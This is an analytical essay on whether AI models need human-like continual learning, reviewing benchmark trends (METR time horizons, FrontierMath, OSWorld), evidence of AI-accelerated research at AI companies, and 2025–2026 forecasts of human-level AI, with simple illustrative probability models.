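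Each use of a skill costs C/n + c, where C is the cost of teaching the model the skill, n is the number of times anyone uses it, and c is the cost of running the model once. Suppose it takes $10 million to teach a model to prepare a common kind of tax return. Over 10 million returns, the teaching adds $1 to the cost of each. A rarer task might cost $100,000 to teach, but if it comes up 1,000 times, the teaching adds $100 to each use. A person who can learn the task in an afternoon may well be cheaper.

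Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem for deep learning. Patel accepts that a developer could train a model to do it, but the training would have to suit the way her laboratory prepares slides, and the next laboratory would need a model trained for its own methods. He thinks most jobs involve a hundred such tasks a day.

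He doesn't count them, though his argument depends heavily on how many there are. A current model might also learn to read the laboratory's slides from a dozen labelled examples in its context window, without further training. The economic argument for training in advance is therefore strongest for common tasks, and for rare ones that a model can learn within a session.

Copies of a model share what it learned in training, but with fixed weights they don't automatically share what each one discovers at work. Patel expects future systems to pool these discoveries, but he expects diminishing returns because the millionth copy working as a consultant will rarely see anything the others missed.

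### Longer tasks and harder problems

The best-known evidence of what models can do with fixed weights comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or roughly a sevenfold increase each year.

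A 50% chance of success is too low for most jobs. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 4 hours at 80%. If we take the first figure as exactly 16, a simple curve fits both:

p = h/(h + t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. Extending the curve to higher success rates shortens the horizon dramatically.

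| Chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 95% (extrapolated) | 51 minutes |
| 99% (extrapolated) | 10 minutes |

The measurements are also uncertain. METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't, and the best models can now do nearly all of METR's tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

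Equal multiples of human time also do not mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early part of METR's trend less impressive, but not the recent part, since the leading models have already covered much of the harder range.

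Progress in mathematics has been even faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch introduced it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the only one that no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

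Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that AI systems have also completed week-long programming tasks in MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch and METR, though they couldn't yet solve the hardest ones. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the benchmark comes from outside the company.

These results show that a model can do difficult intellectual work without learning as people do. But they come mostly from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

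### Tasks that nobody can replay

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that developers can run it thousands of times from the same starting point. For a programming task, they can give a thousand copies of a model identical copies of the code and see which attempts work. It's also easy to check whether an Amazon order went through, but developers can't send a thousand agents through the same checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel thinks this helps explain why models have been slower to learn to use ordinary software than to program.

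A learner that sees only whether each attempt succeeded needs many attempts to detect a small effect. Suppose that one decision raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. If the learner makes n attempts with the decision and n without it, the typical random error in the measured difference is √(0.5/n). The real difference is twice that error when n is about 800, which means 1,600 attempts in total. A data centre can run that many short programming tasks quickly, but nobody can found a company or run for a Senate seat that many times under identical conditions.

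People can't do that either, yet some become good at business and politics. They must learn from feedback other than the final result, such as a customer's reason for leaving or a judge's question. Patel's argument is therefore a strong objection to training on final results alone, but methods that use richer feedback, such as the self-distillation described earlier, may need fewer attempts.

Progress in computer use only partly supports Patel's argument. In 2024 Tianbao Xie and colleagues introduced OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks in everyday programs such as browsers and spreadsheets. People completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. By September 2025 Anthropic was reporting 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a corrected version. That progress was fairly quick, but OSWorld runs on virtual machines that software can reset after every attempt, which is the kind of environment where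 Patel would expect models to improve. The scores don't measure how well models cope with live websites that change without warning.

Patel mentions other possible causes of the lag, including a shortage of good visual training data and the large amount of context that video takes up. He expects models to become good enough at programming to build realistic copies of Slack, Gmail and other applications, which would let models practise using computers on a large scale. The lag may therefore soon disappear, but that would be weak evidence about how models will do in jobs that nobody can simulate.

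Practice on simulated tasks might still carry over to those jobs, as AI companies hope, but METR's newest test results give some reason for doubt. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents an update to the tests that includes more tasks requiring judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

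But a model could design evaluations or score arguments thousands of times in a data centre. These tasks lack an easy and reliable way to check the result. They show that skill at checkable tasks doesn't fully carry over to judgement, but they don't show that repeatability is a separate obstacle.

### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton and Javed object to finishing a model's learning before it is put to work. Their "big world hypothesis", as Sequoia Capital summarises it, holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent knows is an approximation that it has to keep updating. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake".

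Updating can make up for a lack of capacity. Suppose a courier company's program can store only one number, its estimate of how long a delivery takes. Deliveries take 20 minutes in one district and 40 in another, and the driver makes ten in one district before moving to the other. The best fixed estimate is 30 minutes, which is always wrong by 10. A program that repeats the last delivery time is wrong by 20 minutes after each move and correct for the next nine deliveries, for an average error of 2 minutes.

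A larger program could store both times and would need no updates as long as nothing changed, but it would fail when roadworks closed a bridge. Since no program can store everything about the world, some adaptation will always be useful.

The adaptation doesn't have to change the weights. A language model can adjust its estimate using the last delivery time in its context window, just as the one-number program does. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how much adaptation a job needs. Preparing a standard tax return involves a much smaller part of the world than running a company, and the developer can retrain the model when the tax law changes.

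### Work inside AI companies

Benchmarks may exaggerate what models can do in real jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google have published about their staff's use of AI. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Forecasts based on benchmark scores give roughly 9 hours and 6 hours, which are 33 and 41 times higher.

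This gap exists partly because METR measures task length by how long a generally skilled programmer needs. An expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster, so a nine-hour task on METR's scale might take the expert less than an hour.

That difference matters to the dispute because much of it presumably comes from experience. A model can match a capable newcomer on a long task and still fall far short of an employee who knows the work. Naam's comparison is rough, though, because he estimates the benchmark horizons from general capability scores and adjusts OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

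Models appear to be improving despite this gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may be due to researchers changing which tasks they give the agents.

### Why more AI has not meant more profit

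Outside the AI companies, McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. In software, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise correspondingly.

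Workers' own estimates are more favourable. METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is so large.

We would expect results like these if models lack the skills people pick up on the job. A model can write a feature quickly, but somebody still has to know whether users want it and whether it will break another part of the product.

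There are other explanations, however. Firms may need years to reorganise their work, and new code must be tested and reviewed before release. People have limited time for new apps, so downloads might stay flat even if every app were excellent. Competition can force firms to pass the savings on to customers instead of keeping them as profit. McKinsey's measure is also crude, because it would not change if a firm's gain grew from 1% to 10%.

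Patel dismisses slow adoption as "cope". He borrows Byrnes's comparison with skilled immigrants, who find useful work as soon as they arrive, and adds that an AI worker could read all of a company's messages in minutes. But an immigrant takes a job designed for a person, under a manager who knows how to supervise people, and it is clear who is responsible for mistakes. Employers have to work these things out for AI.

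He also said in December 2025 that AI companies earned about four orders of magnitude less than the tens of trillions of dollars paid to knowledge workers each year. That overstates the gap, since OpenAI alone had annualised revenue of over $20 billion in 2025. Revenue is also a poor measure of usefulness, because a developer that charges $1 for $100 worth of a model's work earns only a hundredth of its value.

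A better test would compare jobs within the same firms. If AI helped as little in jobs where all the necessary knowledge is written down as in jobs where employees learn it by experience, slow reorganisation would be the more likely explanation. If it helped much more in the well-documented jobs, that would support Patel.

### Can models find the missing method themselves?

Even if human-like learning proves essential, developers may not have to invent it themselves. Patel says they plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency.

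AI research suits current models better than founding a company does. Much of it is programming, and a computer can run many small experiments from the same starting point. To test a new learning method, an agent could train a model on a fixed 100 million tokens and measure its error on new text. It could repeat this thousands of times, so at least the first stage of the search is checkable and repeatable. Testing whether a method still works in a frontier model is far more expensive, and small experiments don't always predict the result.

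Patel was scornful of the plan in December 2025. He found it implausible that a system without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. He added that if companies expected to automate research soon, they wouldn't bother teaching models to make PowerPoint slides.

Neither objection is decisive. An inventor doesn't need the ability that an invention provides, and a model might find a better learning rule through many cheap experiments. Companies also have good reason to teach models office skills now, because customers pay for those skills and the revenue funds research.

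In experiments so far, AI agents have shown stronger engineering than scientific judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave questions from unpublished research intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the original researchers rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, but they show that agents can write working code without producing acceptable research.

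OpenAI's own records show a similar pattern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents still rarely did high-level planning in the company's September data. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports from the November update that, without help, agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 35% of those to launch training runs and 25% of those to write code for running finished models.

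The same article says that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. Some said they developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent. One credited it with important insights, and another said that his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited all their ideas to people. These are recollections by employees of the company that sells Codex, but they suggest that Codex has started to do more than carry out instructions.

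METR has made the most ambitious attempt to measure the overall effect. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They found that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty.

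The index mainly covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

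Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains for themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with it. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole could speed up far less. If AI makes a share s of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speedup is

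1/((1 − s) + s/12)

The speedup is 2 when s is about 55%. Making that 55% of the work infinitely fast would raise the speedup only to 2.2, because the other 45% would take as long as before. A much larger speedup would require AI to take over some of the remaining work too, which may include choosing what to investigate and judging what a result means.

According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR also saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that finding.

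The doubled pace of progress on benchmarks may have come from improvements to the current recipe, such as better data and more practice environments, rather than from more human-like learning. Anthropic redacted the details of what drove the speedup. The indirect route would have stronger support if AI agents did most of the work of proposing and testing a learning method that greatly reduced the text a model needs, and the method still worked when developers used it in a much larger model.

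## What does the dispute imply for forecasts of AI progress?

Even someone who thinks current models lack an essential ability might expect human-level AI soon if AI agents could discover a better learning method themselves. Forecasters disagree about whether an essential ability is missing and about how likely agents are to discover a better method.

### Extending a trend or waiting for a method

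Some forecasters take a quantity that has been growing steadily, decide what level would match human ability, and extend the curve until it gets there. The AI Futures Project, which published the widely read 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, did this with METR's time horizons to forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) points out that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and that forecasters disagree so strongly about the shape of the curve that they get vastly different dates.

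The group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. It estimates how quickly the extra speed, uplift − 1, doubles. Suppose AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast today and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months. Programmers would then be three times as fast as without AI after a year, and nine times as fast after two.

This calculation doesn't include continual learning or sample efficiency. If AI's lack of them limits how much it helps programmers, the uplift should grow more slowly. If that hasn't happened yet, anyone extending the curve is assuming that it won't, or that researchers will solve the problem in time.

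That assumption has some precedent. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, compared AI progress to Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which depended on many separate inventions. But according to 张's Chinese-language account, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, he took the comparison as a warning that AI might need a fundamentally new technique to keep improving, and that current models might be unable to help invent it.

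Forecasters who think progress depends on a method nobody has found yet have no trend to extrapolate, so they have to guess from history. In June 2025 Patel estimated that it would take seven years for AI to learn on the job as people do. He saw no obvious way to add this kind of learning to current models, but pointed out that GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier.

### How the predictions have fared

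Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as humans do by 2032. An AI video editor with this ability would understand his preferences and audience as deeply after six months as a human editor would. On 24 November, Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 still "can't be my video editor".

Patel also gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager could in a week. It would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices and submit the form. Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, had told him to expect this kind of reliable computer use by the end of 2026. He doubted it because an agent might work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, and because developers had little data on computer use to train it with.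 A year later he asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast why computer use had improved so much more slowly than mathematics and coding. Nobody appears to have shown an agent completing the whole tax job, so Patel was probably right to doubt the earlier date, though his own is still two years away.

Douglas also predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, as Transformer reported that January. He didn't define "satisfying", but on the public evidence this had not happened by early December. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* observed in August that systems still learned from use only through text files and the software that inserts them into the context window. In September O'Neill said that models begin to lose general abilities after hundreds of small weight updates. Models got better at learning within the context window during the year, as their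 scores on new games show. Someone who counts that as continual learning could call the prediction partly right, but such learning falls well short of an employee's steady improvement. Anthropic may have a better method that it hasn't published.

Other forecasts are too distant for anything that happened in 2026 to have refuted them. The Dwarkesh Podcast titled its October 2025 interview with Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, "AGI is still a decade away". Karpathy named the lack of continual learning as one of several problems that would take about a decade to work through. A month later, Sutskever told Patel that a system that could learn as well as a person, and therefore surpass people, was 5 to 20 years away.

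The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Together, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The survey counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Such a system would need whatever professionals learn on the job, though it could have learned this in training. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

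### The revisions of November 2026

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures author who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company with this system would do better using only AI than using the world's best human researchers without AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected the system in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Eli Lifland's median forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to his post quoted in Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

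METR's November report on Anthropic influenced them most. Its estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup, with about 80% of the extra speed due to AI, puts AI's own contribution at

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

Even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the chance of a speedup this large by November had been less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues therefore made new estimates using several methods.

| What they extended | Date of the Superhuman AI Researcher |
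|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", or judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra speedup from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Their earlier model, keeping only simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

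The agreement between these dates provides only limited support for them, because the estimates share much of their evidence. Most depend on METR's partly redacted report or on what AI companies and their staff say about themselves. The February date also comes from a model that gave less than a 4% chance to something that then happened, so the model may be wrong. Keeping only the simulated futures that match what happened doesn't correct the model's other assumptions. Lifland and colleagues discuss several possible errors in their model but reach no firm conclusion about what went wrong.

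Extrapolating a benchmark trend can also give the wrong date for when models will be able to do real work. Naam estimated that models could do tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, compared with roughly 9 hours based on benchmark scores. How much this gap matters depends mostly on the growth rate. If task length doubles every 131 days, as METR estimates for its tests, models would reach month-long tasks (160 working hours) in 1.5 years starting from 9 hours, or 3.3 years starting from 16 minutes. If each doubling takes twice as long on real work, it would take 6.6 years from 16 minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict, though five months is a short period.

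Patel changed his mind too. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He still believes that models lack basic learning abilities, but he now thinks AI could help find the missing methods more quickly than he had thought.

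His main evidence comes from mathematics, where models went in three years from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving famous open problems. They do best on problems with a clear goal, where they persistently try ideas from neighbouring fields. Patel thinks this approach will be even more useful in AI research, because AI companies care whether a method works and don't need a deep theory of why. He gives the example of the transformer, which appeared in 2017. Researchers were already using attention before then, and Douglas has argued that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

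That search looks easier in hindsight than it would have been. O'Neill offers a counterexample in how OpenAI came to build GPT. DeepMind was trying to create intelligence through games when Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to predict the next token in large amounts of text. An automated researcher trying to raise game scores would have had little reason to switch to predicting text. If the missing method requires a similar change of goal, skill at well-defined problems may not be enough to find it.

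*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought the opposing views together in November. Kokotajlo expects limitations such as data inefficiency to "melt away" once AI research is fully automated. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better AI researchers could speed up progress so much without more computing power and data. He gives a 10% to 20% chance of such a feedback loop within three years, and his median estimate for full automation is 2040. Zvi thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

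These forecasts concern different events, so their dates shouldn't be read as rival answers to one question.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures authors | AI replaces a company's whole research staff | Probably 2027 |
| Patel (2025) | AI does a small business's taxes | Even odds by 2028 |
| Patel (2026) | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Patel (2025) | AI learns office work as well as a person | Even odds by 2032 |
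| Karpathy | AGI | About 2035 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Sutskever | AI learns as well as a person | 2030 to 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

### A forecast with two cases

A small model can show which disagreements matter most. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Let p be the chance that human-level AI needs a new learning method. If it doesn't, suppose there is a 60% chance of human-level systems by 2030. If it does, researchers have four years to find the method, with the same chance h of success each year, and finding it is enough. The total chance is

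P = (1 − p) × 0.6 + p × (1 − (1 − h)⁴)

With h = 10%, the chance of finding the method within four years is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. With p = 0.5, the total is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.34, or about 47%.

| Chance that a new method is necessary | Total if h is 10% a year | Total if h is 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 34% |
| 90% | 37% | 13% |

People who argue only about whether current methods are enough leave out how hard a new method would be to find, which also affects the forecast. If the chance of finding one is 2% a year, raising p, the probability that one is needed, from 50% to 90% lowers the forecast by 21 percentage points. If the chance is 10% a year, the same change lowers it by only 10 points. Two people could both be 90% sure that deep learning needs a new method and still give forecasts of 37% and 13%, because the first assumes a 10% yearly chance of finding it and the second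 assumes 2%.

Automated research would make h rise over time. Suppose h is 10% for two years and then 40% for the next two, because automated researchers have joined the search. The chance of finding the method within those four years is then 1 − 0.9² × 0.6², or 71%, and the total is about 70% even with p = 0.9. Patel's new forecast follows this reasoning. He can keep a high p and still expect human-level AI soon, as long as he believes that h will soon rise sharply.

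The jump also might not happen. In 2025 Patel argued that the computing power used for training, which had been growing more than fourfold a year, could not sustain that rate beyond 2030. He expected the yearly chance of reaching AGI to fall sharply after that. A forecaster who agrees should not keep h fixed into the 2030s.

The model also assumes that finding a new method would be enough, which is generous because developers would still have to make the method work at scale, train a large model with it and fix whatever problem came next. If finding the method gave only a 60% chance of success, as in the other case, the total for p = 0.9 and h = 10% would fall from 37% to 25%.

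### Would a solution speed up progress abruptly?

Copies of a model could combine what they learn directly, whereas people can share what they learn only by teaching it. If 100,000 copies each worked 2,000 hours in a year, they would gather 100,000 person-years of experience, equal to 2,500 forty-year careers. Patel wrote in 2025 that a model which pooled such experience would in effect be learning every job at once, and might become a superintelligence without further improvement in its algorithms.

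Computing power is another reason to expect a jump. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel in 2025, put the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs of 10²⁷ soon, over 3,000 times as many. If developers found a method that learned as much as a brain does from the same data and computation, they could immediately run it on a far larger scale, and Greenblatt thought the result would be vastly superhuman. He concluded that the first successful methods would probably either learn less from each example than people do or use more computation per example.

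In a December 2025 post republished on the EA Forum, Patel gave several reasons to expect continual learning to be solved gradually instead. He compared it to in-context learning, which developers have improved gradually since GPT-3. He expected a company to release an early version in 2026, competitors to work out how it was done, and human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years. He also suggested that the benefit of deploying more copies might follow a power law. For example, if errors fell in proportion to n^−0.3, where n is the number of copies, a thousand copies pooling their experience would make about an eighth as many errors as one copy, and it would take a million copies to cut errors by another factor of eight.

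Part of this gradual process may have started. O'Neill described how the programming company Cursor tests its Composer model every five hours and releases the new version only if it has improved. He discussed this with two other researchers, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Beren Millidge of Zyphra, on Patel's podcast in September. According to 张, all three expected the time between new models to shrink from three months to a week, then a day and finally an hour, at which point continual learning would be solved.

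But more frequent updates would make a model start forgetting sooner. At one update every five hours, a model would receive 300 updates in about two months, and O'Neill said that abilities start to disappear after hundreds of small updates for a single company or task. Updates from reinforcement learning preserve old abilities better because they barely change the weights, but for the same reason they add little new knowledge. Millidge added that a model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving, which is why developers still start again with new base models. Shorter release cycles alone probably won't lead to continual learning.

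A series of gradual improvements could still look abrupt if it happened quickly. Patel now expects automated research to produce in one year as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, or about six years' worth. At that speed, the 5 to 10 years of work he thinks continual learning needs would take 10 to 20 months. An *AI 2027* co-author made a similar argument in a comment on Patel's 2025 post. He expected weekly and then daily fine-tuning on experience from real work, followed within the same year by something more elegant, and gave even odds of flexible learning on the job by the end of 2028. Both sides expect crude versions to come first, so their disagreement over timing is mostly about whether AI will speed up research.

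### Measurements that should change a forecast

| Measurement | Reason for an earlier date | Reason for a later date |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from experience on EBR-bench and Continual Learning Bench | Gains keep growing over long series of tasks | First attempts improve but gains from practice do not |
| Practice needed to master an unfamiliar video game | It falls to the few hours a person needs | Models still need thousands of attempts |
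| Text needed to train a model to a given level | A large model needs a tenth as much | Savings in small models disappear in large ones |
| Weight updates before old abilities decline | Thousands, with safety training intact | Still only hundreds |
| Length of real tasks that agents complete | It doubles as quickly as on METR's tests | It keeps growing more slowly |
| New learning methods proposed by AI | One greatly reduces the data a frontier model needs | People still supply the central ideas |

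Better results from practice would make it less likely that human-level AI needs a new method, and so would lower p in the two-case model. If AI discovered a learning method, that would raise h instead, and the forecast should move earlier even if models were still poor at learning on the job.

Patel proposes measuring how quickly AI masters a video game it has never seen. Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game shop. That would be impressive, but it would be weak evidence of an ability to learn unless someone also recorded how much practice each game took and whether the model had trained on similar games. Beating a game after ten hours of practice would be much stronger evidence than beating it after ten thousand.

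Zvi reported in early December that OpenAI had suggested another measure by publishing the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2 gives a perplexity of 7.4, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens. Falling perplexity shows that pretraining is still improving, but a developer can lower it by training on more text. To show whether its models are becoming more sample-efficient, OpenAI would also have to publish how many tokens each one trained on.
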